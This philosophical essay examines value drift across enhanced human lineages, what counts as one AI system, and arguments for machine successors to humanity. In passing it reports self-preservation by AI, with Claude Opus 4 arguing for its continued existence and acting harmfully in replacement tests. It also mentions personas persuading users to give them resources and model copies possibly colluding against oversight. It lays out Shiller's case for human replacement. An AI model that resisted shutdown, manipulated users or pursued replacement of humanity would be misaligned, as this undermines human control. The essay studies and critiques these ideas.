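For the first claim, Bostrom relies partly on what people already want. In one survey he cites, only 27 percent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 percent said that reaching that age would be worth a lifetime of careful diet, exercise and no alcohol. He also compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley. The tribe doesn't know what lies beyond the mountains, but it would be odd to assume that everything worth having is in the valley. The comparison gives people good reason to explore what they could become, though it doesn't yet show that they should change.

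The second claim is harder to defend, because a life that is good for one person might not be good for another to take on. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs would gain nothing if turning into Haydn meant losing all his own memories, goals and character. Bostrom replies that someone could become posthuman and keep most of these. He thinks the case is strongest if the changes are gradual and add new capacities while leaving the person able to use her old ones. It also helps if she chooses each step freely, keeps her memories and many of her desires and relationships, and can see the change as part of her own life story.

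Bostrom mainly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has capacities that a baby could not imagine and has forgotten almost everything about being a baby, but nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. He argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune.

This argument is about a single life and does not easily apply to a lineage. No one in the fiftieth generation used to be human, so no one in it has benefited by becoming posthuman. Its members also did not choose the steps that produced them. Transhumanists, as Bostrom describes them in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), hold that parents should normally be free to choose enhancements for their children, which is different from choosing for oneself. His first claim does apply, since the later lives may be very good for those who live them. But the ancestors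 also need some reason to want these descendants rather than others who would be more like themselves.

### Agar's reply

*Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021) summarizes two books in which the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people have good reasons to stay roughly as they are. Agar supports moderate enhancement, which takes people up to or near the best that humans can now do, and rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. He bases this on what he calls species relativism, the view that experiences which members of one species are right to value may have no value for members of another. Radical enhancement might therefore give people more of some things they want, such as longer lives, but less of others that matter to them because they are human.

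Agar also doubts that posthumans would still enjoy what we enjoy. Bostrom thinks they might, since someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still like folk songs. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, agrees with Agar, noting that few humans get much joy from picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do. But chimpanzees did not raise us, whereas parents in a slowly changing lineage teach their children songs and games, and each generation can pass on those it still likes. Some would probably last a long time, though any particular one might not.

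Blackford objects that people differ too much for all humans to share a rich set of values. Many also resent human limits, so the wish to escape those limits may itself be a human value. He also thinks Agar's argument depends little on the idea of a species, which Agar defines by interbreeding. Agar worries, for example, that people who never aged would become terrified of accidents, but that would be just as bad if they could still have children with everyone else. The definition is especially unhelpful when change is gradual, because each generation could have children with the one before.

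Agar's stronger point is that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people judge it. Someone might make a choice that is bad by her present values and later be glad of it because it gave her new ones. Blackford answers that people make such choices all the time. They become parents, soldiers or doctors knowing that they will come to care about different things, and they may welcome that. But they can first observe people who have already made those choices, whereas there are no posthumans to observe yet. This also weakens Bostrom's comparison with growing up, since children live among adults.

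### Extinction without a catastrophe

In Salon (2023), Torres accuses transhumanists and their allies of being ready to welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if it marks the next stage of evolution. Torres calls the aim of replacing our species with posthumans a form of "pro-extinctionism", partly because *Homo sapiens* would be unlikely to survive long in a world run by posthumans.

That last reason applies when enhanced and unenhanced people live side by side, as in Torres's example, where the new species appears within a generation or two. Some people would refuse enhancement, and many more would never have access to it. Bronstein points out that the world's poorest people still lack protection from malaria, so they are unlikely to get early access to a treatment for ageing. Agar fears that posthumans might treat unenhanced people as mere means. These objections are serious, but they concern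 how powerful people would treat others alive at the same time.

If everyone changes together over thousands of years, no group gets left behind. *Homo sapiens* may still end, which is a loss to anyone who values the species for itself. But nobody has died early, and there need not be fewer future lives. The word "extinction" usually suggests both early deaths and fewer future lives, so it makes the gradual case sound more like a disaster than the facts justify.

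### How quickly could values disappear?

Value drift, the gradual change of values along a lineage, might still leave the descendants caring about nothing their ancestors cared about. As a toy example, suppose each generation keeps 95 percent of its parents' values and replaces the rest with new ones. The share of the first generation's values that remains after *n* generations is then 0.95^*n*. The table also shows the result if each generation keeps 99 percent.

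| Generations | Years, at 25 a generation | Original values left, if each keeps 95% | Original values left, if each keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 250 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 500 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 1,250 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.6% | 37% |

If each generation gives up one in twenty of its parents' values, only about 8 percent of the original values remain after fifty generations.

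This assumes that every value is equally likely to be dropped. Suppose instead that 30 of the first generation's 100 values never change, perhaps because nobody could raise children or keep friends without them, and that only the other 70 can be lost. The first parents would still see their children drop five values, but after fifty generations about 32 of the original values would remain instead of 8. People who redesign themselves could lose this protection by changing the bodies and childhoods that had kept those 30 values in place.

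Values can also come back. In the novel, love disappears among the Great Brains and returns in the Fifth Men, because the Great Brains learned its importance from people who still felt it. Whether a value has survived also depends on how broadly it is defined. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which the economist Robin Hanson asks what a music lover wants to preserve. It could be a particular song, a genre such as hip hop, music in general, or any difficult and expressive activity that people enjoy. Every song someone loves may be lost even though music survives. Hanson sees no principle for choosing between these definitions. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value.

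The percentages also give every value equal weight. A society could keep 95 of its 100 values and lose the one that stopped it from torturing prisoners. The percentages don't show why a value changed, either. Someone who stops defending slavery after learning how slaves live may be applying a dislike of cruelty she had all along. Someone else may stop because slavery no longer pays, and the calculation would still count one lost value for each of them.

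### Each generation approves of the next

Suppose every generation would accept successors who keep at least 90 percent of its values. In the 95 percent example, the first generation would approve of its children and, just barely, of its grandchildren, but it would reject its great-grandchildren, who keep only 86 percent. The same would be true of every later generation. Each generation would approve of the changes it made, even though those changes led towards descendants it would reject.

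Approval is not transitive, as numerical identity is. Fifty generations of parents may each have agreed to one change, but no one agreed to all fifty. The children did not agree to the changes made to them, and if they are pleased with the result, their parents may have designed them to be pleased. In *Last and First Men*, the Great Brains breed a strain of people whose wills they control completely. These people's obedience would not show that it was right to make them. Approval is better evidence when it comes from people who could have objected, as the Fifth Men did.

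The first generation's rejection does not settle the matter either. It may rest on ignorance or dislike of the unfamiliar, and it is not obvious why people should have a veto over how others live 1,250 years later. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asks why our descendants should not choose what they become, as we do. That is a good argument against trying to control distant generations, but it is less help to parents who are about to design a child. The child cannot choose the desires she starts with, so her parents have to decide for her, even if they decide not to alter her.

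Consent at each step can therefore show that nobody was forced to take it, but not that the eventual result is good. Blackford recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to assess the results. These pauses would catch mistakes that show up within a generation or two, but would be much worse at catching a slow drift in values, because the people making the assessment would judge by the values they had at the time. They could make the test stricter by also asking how the founders would have judged them, and by requiring themselves to explain any disagreement.

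### How far we already are from our ancestors

Fifty generations ago was roughly the eighth century, and Hanson thinks people's values have changed enormously over such periods. Lantz reports Hanson's list of things that would dismay people from the ancient world: we no longer worship their gods, defer to our elders or honour our family lines, and we put romance before duty to relatives. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock and find much to like. He thinks such a person would come to agree with us about slavery on reflection, and might stop worshipping Apollo on learning that it brought no practical benefit. Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC.

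Neither of them can test these guesses, and both could be partly right. An eighth-century monk would probably recognise our love for our children and our admiration for scholars, but be appalled that so many of us never pray. He and a modern atheist would disagree about how much prayer matters, and therefore about whether people have kept the most important things.

In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), Hanson argues that our descendants were always going to have very different values, even without artificial intelligence. Human culture is highly flexible and has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He also argues that people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them. Blackford makes a similar point about sexual taboos and old justifications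 for war, which our ancestors might have protected if they had foreseen their decline. Both arguments are useful warnings against giving any one generation a veto. But we judge these changes by the values they gave us, so it is not surprising that we are glad nobody stopped them.

Hanson also thinks people should side with their descendants however strange they are. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that natural selection favours this attitude, and that most human "genes" are now in culture rather than in DNA. But people have little reason to adopt an attitude just because natural selection favours it. Bostrom notes that he knows of no moral philosopher who thinks a good human life is one that spreads as many of one's genes as possible. The claim about culture further weakens Hanson's case, because if we pass on mainly culture, descendants who have abandoned our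 culture have inherited very little from us.

### Telling progress from drift

A lineage whose values changed at random would still seem to have made moral progress to its latest members, because they would judge their ancestors by their own values. In the 95 percent example, the fiftieth generation would find that the first shared about 8 percent of its values, that its ancestors ten generations back shared 60 percent, and that its parents shared 95 percent. Gwern's *The Narrowing Circle* makes the general point that random data can look patterned, especially after a little editing.

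Better evidence of progress would be that people changed their minds for reasons that those who held the old view could recognise, as when a slave owner learns how slaves live. It would also help if separate societies reached the same conclusion, or if people kept to it when it went against their interests. In the debate with Mowshowitz, Hanson says that argument has rarely changed people's values, and that people mostly go along with a changing world. In a later *Overcoming Bias* post, "Mistaking Context for Virtue" (October 2026), he asks readers to imagine giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and knowledge. If they soon came to think as we do, our attitudes would owe more to our circumstances than to our being better people. Our attitudes might still be better than the old ones, since causes unrelated to morality can have good results.

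Hanson has since become worried about cultural change himself. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that cultures need enough variety and enough selection between them, or they will drift into habits that harm their own survival. He uses "drift" more narrowly here, for change that nothing corrects. Selection could correct a society that had stopped having children, but not a cruel one that was very good at surviving, as the Great Brains were until they made the Fifth Men.

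Enhancing descendants' intelligence would not necessarily improve their moral reasoning. For thousands of years the Great Brains, though far more intelligent than their makers, took other people's love for one another as a sign of low mental development. They corrected the mistake only because they had kept a few of those people alive to study. A lineage that altered all its children in the same way would have no unaltered people left to learn from.

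## AI systems that are copied, retrained and retired

AI systems are harder to count than the members of a human lineage, who each have one body and one life however far the lineage changes. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, its makers can copy it exactly, and a single conversation can continue while the software behind it changes. People therefore have to decide what "the system" is before asking whether it has survived.

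The question matters even if no AI system is conscious. A company needs to know whether the safety tests it ran last month still apply after an update, and whether a permission it gave to one program extends to that program's copies.

### What "the AI" could refer to

Most chatbots run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training a model sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. The weights then normally stay fixed while many machines run the model at once.

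*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates for what a user is dealing with. One is the model itself, meaning its weights and architecture. Another is a physical instance, which is particular hardware running the model for a time. A third is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware. A fourth is a thread, which is the whole conversation, even if another model takes over partway through. The last is a character, or persona, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play.

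In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", which behave as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they really do. He identifies the quasi-agent with the conversation thread. Beckmann and Butlin explain that he rejects the model as a candidate because it stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves too differently across conversations for one set of beliefs to fit. Hardware does not fit either, because a conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and one chip may work on several conversations at once. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which customers can rely on even though no single machine has to hold it.

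Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks growing from one root system. Pando is a single organism in one sense and thousands of trees in another, since felling one trunk leaves the rest standing. Kulveit adds that one set of weights can support several characters, and that developers could probably train a different model to play an existing character.

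### Two conversations, seven counts

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a conversation with the same company's chatbot. Ana's starts on a server in New York and continues on one in Texas, and both servers run the company's older model. Halfway through her conversation, the chatbot switches from playing a helpful assistant to playing a mystic who claims to be conscious. Ben's conversation starts on the same New York server with the older model, but the company then moves it to a newer model in California, which plays the same helpful assistant.

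| What counts as one AI | Number involved | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 2 | When nobody has a copy of the weights |
| A physical instance | 3 | When the server stops running the model |
| A virtual instance | 3 | When the conversation stops or another model takes over |
| A thread | 2 | When the conversation stops |
| A character within one virtual instance | 4 | When the character changes or the virtual instance ends |
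| A character as one model plays it | 3 | When that model can no longer play it |
| A character, whichever model plays it | 2 | When no model can play it |

Some of the numbers match, but they are counts of different things. Ben's change of model ends a virtual instance but not a thread, while Ana's change of character ends neither. Some endings may also be temporary. If the company saves the transcript, Ana could reopen her conversation a year later, and it is unclear whether the thread would have stopped existing in the meantime.

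### What connects one step to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that users talk to the same individual throughout a conversation with an AI system, and he calls the impression that they do the "persisting interlocutor illusion". As Beckmann and Butlin describe his view, only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step to the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual.

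Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps have much richer connections. When a model processes a token, it stores intermediate results that it reuses at later steps. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links. Some of them carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found a representation of the word "rabbit" before the model wrote the line's first word. Later steps drew on that representation, and the line ended with "rabbit".

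A different model can't use these stored results, so if it takes over in the middle of the line, it has to process the transcript again and may end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore reject the thread view and say that Ben's conversation contains two minds, if it contains any. When the same model continues on another server, it usually has to process the transcript again too, but it reaches nearly identical internal states. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this is one virtual instance with interruptions or a series of instances that each reconstruct their predecessor's history. Parfit's teletransporter raised the same question, and something similar happens in the middle of ordinary conversations with these models.

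Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted from its usual assistant character. They edited the stored results from the model's earlier turns without changing the transcript or weights, then asked "who are you?" ten times. Every time, the unedited model said it was a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model said it was a language model. This is good evidence against Birch's claim that only the transcript and weights connect the steps in a conversation, although it comes from one conversation with one model and doesn't show that the connections form a mind.

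The experiment also suggests that characters have a real basis inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that a mind, if there is one, lasts only as long as its character. On this view, Ana would have talked to two minds, first the assistant and then the mystic. A problem with this view is that the mystic would begin its existence with access to everything the assistant had stored. By comparison, most people think Phineas Gage survived his change of character, partly because he kept his memories.

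### What ends when a company retires a model

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep model weights for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every model it has released publicly and those it uses heavily internally. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it and record any preferences it expresses about future models, without committing to act on them.

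The company gives four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. Some models have also behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when facing replacement. Claude Opus 4, for example, argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values, and took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. The last and most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

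Retirement ends public access to a model, but the model remains in storage. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations*, a page for software developers, that it hopes to make past models publicly available again. The stored weights are more like the bucardo's frozen cells than the dire wolf's broken DNA, since nobody would have to reconstruct anything. With the weights alone, Anthropic could start new conversations with the same character. To continue an old conversation, it would also need the transcript, because the weights do not contain the jokes and other history that a user shared with the model.

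Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and the company gave it a place to publish essays after it asked for an outlet for its "musings and reflections". In its interview, the model said it hoped its "spark" would "endure in some form". If that means later models should share some of Opus 3's character or values, storing its weights would not be enough to fulfil the hope.

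Anthropic says that it is uncertain about the moral status of its models and that the interview setting can bias their answers. It is also unclear whose answers they are. An interview is one conversation, and another conversation with the same weights might go differently. If the AI is the virtual instance, then the AI that answered the questions about retirement ended with the interview, and would have ended then even if Anthropic had kept the model in service.

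### Following a trait instead of a system

In *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026), Ilya Shkrob of Argonne National Laboratory offers a way to describe what happens to a system without first deciding what the system is. Shkrob follows a chosen trait, such as honesty, willingness to accept correction, or a legal obligation, through a series of changes.

1. Draw each version of the system as a point and each modification, such as a training run, as an arrow to the next version.
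2. List the traits to follow in each version.
3. For each modification *f* and trait *t*, state which traits in the next version descend from *t*. This set, written *R_f*(*t*), may have no members, one or several.
4. Follow the arrows in order. If a trait has several descendants, collect the descendants of every one of them at the next step.
5. Call the trait "dead" if it has no descendants at some stage, "preserved" if it has exactly one at every stage, and "diluted" if it always has at least one and at some stage has more than one.

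"Diluted" does not mean weakened. It means only that the history no longer picks out a single descendant.

Suppose a developer starts with an honest model and calls its honesty *h*₀. She fine-tunes the model on tax questions, training it a little further on a narrow set of examples. Testers find that it is still honest, so *R_f*(*h*₀) = {*h*₁}. She then copies the model for two clients, and each copy is honest, so *R_c*(*h*₁) = {*h*_A, *h*_B}. The number of descendants stays at one after fine-tuning and rises to two after copying, so honesty is diluted, although both copies are as honest as the model they were copied from.

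| Case | At the start | After fine-tuning | After copying | Status of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies drawn as parts of one version | 1 | 1 | 2 | Diluted |
| Each copy drawn as a separate version | 1 | 1 | 1 on each path | Preserved on each path |
| Fine-tuning destroys honesty | 1 | 0 | 0 | Dead |

The first two rows describe the same events, so the difference between "diluted" and "preserved" depends only on how the developer draws the diagram. In the third row, copying cannot bring honesty back, because a trait with no descendants at one stage has none later. If she later trained a dishonest copy to be honest, she would have to redraw the diagram to count this as the old honesty returning.

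Shkrob's method cannot show whether a fine-tuned model is honest, so the testers have to check. Training a model on tax may also change its answers about other subjects. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave violent and deceptive advice on unrelated subjects, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not.

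### When two copies are interchangeable

Shkrob calls a rule structural if it relies only on the diagram and ignores labels such as A and B. Suppose we use such a rule to decide whether *h*_A and *h*_B are heirs of the original trait, and swapping them would leave every arrow and line of descent in the diagram unchanged. The rule must give the same result for both, because the swap changes nothing it can use. Both may count as heirs, both may be rejected or both may be left undecided, but the rule cannot select only one.

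Shkrob compares this to the two square roots of −1, *i* and −*i*. Nothing in the arithmetic of the real numbers distinguishes them, so mathematicians choose one by convention. He acknowledges that the result follows directly from his definition of a structural rule. The result is still useful because it shows that studying the same diagram more carefully will never reveal which copy is the true successor.

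This hardly matters for honesty, since both copies can be honest, but it matters for something that only one of them may have, such as authority to spend 10,000 dollars of a client's money. The client could add details to the diagram that distinguish the copies, consider only one copy from the start, or adopt an outside rule, such as giving the authority to the copy named in a contract. Added details do not justify a choice by themselves. For example, the fact that the copies run in different cities is no reason to trust one over the other.

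The closest-continuer account of personal identity faces the same kind of tie. It seems absurd that a convention could decide which person survives, but a convention is adequate for deciding which program may spend the money. The client can choose that convention before anyone makes the copies.

Shkrob's three statuses do not cover the reverse case, in which several traits converge on one. Suppose the developer trains a single new model to imitate both a bluntly honest model and a tactfully honest one. If both kinds of honesty lead to the same trait in the new model, each counts as preserved, even though the difference between them has disappeared. Shkrob admits that convergence is as common as branching when developers modify AI systems, but he leaves it to future work. For now, his method is of little help with mergers, which were also the hardest cases to describe in the history of human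 populations.

Even a complete diagram can be hard to check. Shkrob proves that when no sequence of modifications returns to an earlier version, deciding whether any possible sequence would eliminate a trait is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. He notes that this result concerns the worst case and that auditing a real system might be easier.

### Does identity have to become looser?

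Some writers think artificial minds will strain the ordinary concepts of mind and self. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asks whether any conception of consciousness could fit such systems, and notes that Aquinas made a similarly detailed study of angels. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no clearly correct way to count AI minds.

That would not make identity itself any less strict. A library with ten copies of *Emma* has one book or ten, depending on whether we count works or volumes, and neither answer requires a new concept of sameness. Likewise, every row of the table about Ana and Ben gives a definite number once we know what to count. It can be unclear how much retraining produces a new model or where one character becomes another, but persons and species have borderline cases too.

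More plausibly, familiar puzzles about identity have become practical. Many chat programs let users edit an earlier message and continue from there, which produces two conversations with a shared past. Parfit had to imagine surgeons who could do this to a person. His cases start with someone whose body, memories and character belong together and then separate them, whereas the corresponding features of an AI system may never have belonged together. The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a hypothetical case in which developers have Claude and GPT take turns in one conversation and train them as a single player. The two would share a context and a reward but have different weights. With AI, people can therefore disagree about what existed in the first place, even before anyone copies or divides it.

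Whether copies of an AI count as one individual or several can have practical consequences. Kulveit points out that many safety plans set AI systems against each other and assume that they will act as separate players. He invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make their right hand fence with their left. A real fight is difficult because the person knows too much about what both hands will do. Two copies of a model might be bad at guarding each other for a similar reason, even if they run on separate machines in separate conversations.

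The third answer is to stop asking about identity and track particular traits, such as values. For many decisions this is the best approach. An engineer who wants to know whether an update is safe should test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, and it makes no difference whether she calls it the same model. But she has to choose which traits to track and how finely to distinguish them. She may miss a loss if her categories are too broad, and if they are very narrow, almost every update will seem to destroy something.

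People also cannot work out from traits alone who made a promise, who is to blame or who has been harmed. Two copies may both be as honest as the system that signed a contract, but the client still needs to know which of them has to carry it out. If AI systems turn out to have interests, people will need to know whether deleting one harms a single subject, thousands or none. They could not learn this from a list of the traits that survive in other systems, just as a dead woman's friends cannot conclude that she is alive because her daughters share her kindness.

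## Machines as successors to humanity

People who hope that machines will one day take humanity's place often describe them as our children. A daughter can carry on what her mother cared about without being the same person.

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to inherit human culture and develop it until human genes had no further part to play. Moravec calls such machines "ourselves in more potent form" in a passage quoted in Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in a 1994 article whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered that they would, but that they would be our children. Both men also hoped that people could move their own minds into machines and survive in that form. Whether machines really are like children matters much more if engineers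 build them from scratch, because then nobody now alive survives as one of them.

Others preferred machines because humans suffer and die. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes the line "First we suffer, then we die" from Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who made a case for human extinction in *Beyond Humanity*.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller turned this complaint into a careful argument. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) concludes that people should let their species die out once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. The argument runs as follows.

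1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match human minds in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness.
2. They will find it fairly easy to leave out human defects, such as ageing, cruelty, prejudice and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. So artificial beings could have much better lives than human beings.
4. The land, energy and effort that sustain people could sustain these beings more efficiently.
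5. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people then alive.
7. So people should let humanity die out and give its resources to artificial successors.

Shiller imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with artificial offspring to keep the final one company. He does not want to kill anyone or forbid anyone to have children. He says replacement would be the decent thing to do, but leaves open whether refusing it would be wrong.

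For the first step, Shiller argues briefly in a footnote that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, a machine made of them could act as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it had experiences too. He admits that people might reasonably doubt whether anyone could ever know that it did. This doubt is a bigger problem than he allows, because people can postpone replacement but may not be able to undo it. Suppose the successors' utopia would last a billion years. Spending a thousand years finding out whether they are conscious would use up a millionth of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about one in a million. Shiller says that a perpetual utopia would strengthen the case for replacement, but the longer the utopia would last, the smaller the share of it that would be lost by waiting.

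Developers of today's leading systems train a model on a vast amount of human writing, which includes human vices, and then adjust its behaviour, rather than choosing its traits from a list as the second step suggests. The adjustments can have unexpected effects, as with the model that gave violent advice after training on insecure code. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is more hopeful, because developers can aim at virtue whereas evolution had no such aim, and thinks AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. That may be right, but politeness in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would treat people who no longer had any power over it.

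One objection to the third step is that struggle and failure make human lives better. Shiller replies that designers could include as much of both as was good for their creations, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. The reply is convincing, although the designers would still have to know the right amount. People could also try to remove their own defects, but Shiller expects building new minds to be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair.

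The fourth step depends on facts about machines that don't exist yet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, less than one of the chips used to run today's large models. But people in rich countries use dozens of times more for heating, transport and everything else. Even if machines turn out to be far more efficient, that is a stronger reason to create many of them than to have no humans. Shiller himself would accept a few small human communities for the sake of diversity.

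If successors can leave Earth, they could share the universe with a large human population and give up little of it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which current values govern nearby space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. If people kept everything within a billion light years and the successors could reach ten billion, the human share would be a thousandth of the whole, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

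Shiller defends the fifth step by comparing it with our duty not to ruin the climate. Different policies lead to different people being born, so those who suffer from a bad policy may owe their existence to it. If the policy is still wrong, Shiller thinks the reason must be that we chose a worse-off population over a better-off one. He argues that for the same reason we should choose a better-off population of machines over a human one. He adds that if we counted future harms but not future benefits, we would have to reject almost every policy with long-term effects, since nearly all of them do some harm.

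However, many people want to protect the climate because they care about their own descendants, or about a community their descendants will belong to. That concern gives them no reason to replace their descendants with happier strangers. Shiller's argument therefore depends on who counts as our future generations. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, similarly asks why the "us" in warnings that AI may kill "us" all could not include AI systems.

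The sixth step is the hardest to reconcile with Shiller's respect for people's choices. If everyone wanted to stop having children, extinction might do them little harm. But if even 10,000 people refused and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, the population would return to eight billion in less than 1,400 years. Voluntary extinction therefore needs almost everyone to agree in every generation. Without that agreement, replacement requires force, which Shiller rules out.

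Shiller accepts that readers may take his argument as proof that one of its assumptions is false. But he warns them to set aside their attachment to their own species first, because he thinks it resembles a bias towards one's own race or sex.

### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) regard human extinction as a tragedy but still recommend preparing machine successors. If runaway climate change or a pandemic were going to kill everyone, the successors could preserve some of what was valuable about human life. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, Erler (2024) describes the plan as a kind of insurance policy. It most resembles life insurance, because the benefit would come only after humanity was extinct.

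Erler objects that the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. He also doubts that the plan would work if a superintelligent AI caused the extinction, because the AI might have its own uses for the successors' computing power. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might be able to resist if it were already in place. Erler replies that, in that case, friendly AI systems strong enough to protect the successors should also be strong enough to protect humanity.

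Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a machine that wiped out humanity might be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely if the machine is an unconscious tool that followed its instructions perversely, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. But he concedes that having no fallback could be irresponsible, since nobody can be sure of preventing every disaster.

Erler's other main concern is that Lavazza and Vilaça seem willing to accept successors with no conscious experience. He explains how a person might even survive as such a successor, if psychological continuity is enough for survival. If memories and desires are defined by their function rather than by how they feel, an unconscious machine could carry on a person's. And if knowledge or achievement can be good for someone without being felt, surviving this way might be good for the person too.

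Erler finds these assumptions unconvincing. He expects that few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we played brilliant chess or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. The example is persuasive about what is good for the sleepwalker, though a novelist might still want her book finished for its own sake.

Erler therefore thinks the insurance would be worth much more if the successors were conscious. He adds that if people could survive as conscious machines, the species might disappear without its members dying, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction. Either kind of insurance would require a way to tell whether a machine was conscious.

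### The "worthy successor"

The debate has since spread from philosophy journals to the AI industry. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. People now call the view that AI should take humanity's place "successionism".

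Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has organised meetings and a podcast around this idea. In an invitation to a San Francisco event, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he said he was interested in a "posthuman transition" and not in AI that remains a tool forever. He wants developers to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place.

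Faggella held another symposium in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he told the audience that consciousness, and the moral value that comes with it, might be the rarest and most precious thing that exists. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience we cannot imagine, he thought we should consider letting it.

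This implies at least two tests for a successor. It must be conscious, or it would not carry on what matters, and it must be able to create and spread value better than we can. The cosmologist Martin Rees, whom Faggella interviews in *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, also thinks wasting the chance of a more diverse future would be worse than losing our species.

Faggella's definition adds a third test, that people would gladly approve of the successor. A machine could easily pass this test by being persuasive rather than by deserving approval. Kulveit points out that some ChatGPT 4o personas persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. More capable systems may become better at persuasion without becoming wiser, so people's approval would be little evidence of a successor's worth unless they had formed it independently.

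People at the New York meeting wanted different things. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that most of the room probably disagreed. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI but expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a milder ideal. In another of Faggella's interviews, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, he hopes that the successor will be our own civilisation after AI has helped it become wiser.

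The number of successionists is hard to estimate. Vox found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium and concluded that the view is not fringe, but attendance at an invitation-only event does not show what the guests believed or how common their beliefs are. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks few people hold the view but some of them are very influential.

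Vox replied to Faggella that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to sacrifice humanity for the sake of the cosmos, which cannot enjoy the result. It is less effective against Shiller, because conscious successors would also be valuable to themselves.

### Attachment to one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity with a successor because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She does not argue that only human beings have value, which she says she would find hard to defend. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists ask her to do something similar to her species. If extinction were nearly certain, she would support building a worthy successor,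 as Lavazza and Vilaça do.

Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement if every generation came from the last and approved of the next. She contrasts two cases in which chimpanzees give way to something better. In one, they evolve into humans (strictly, the two species evolved from a common ancestor). In the other, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

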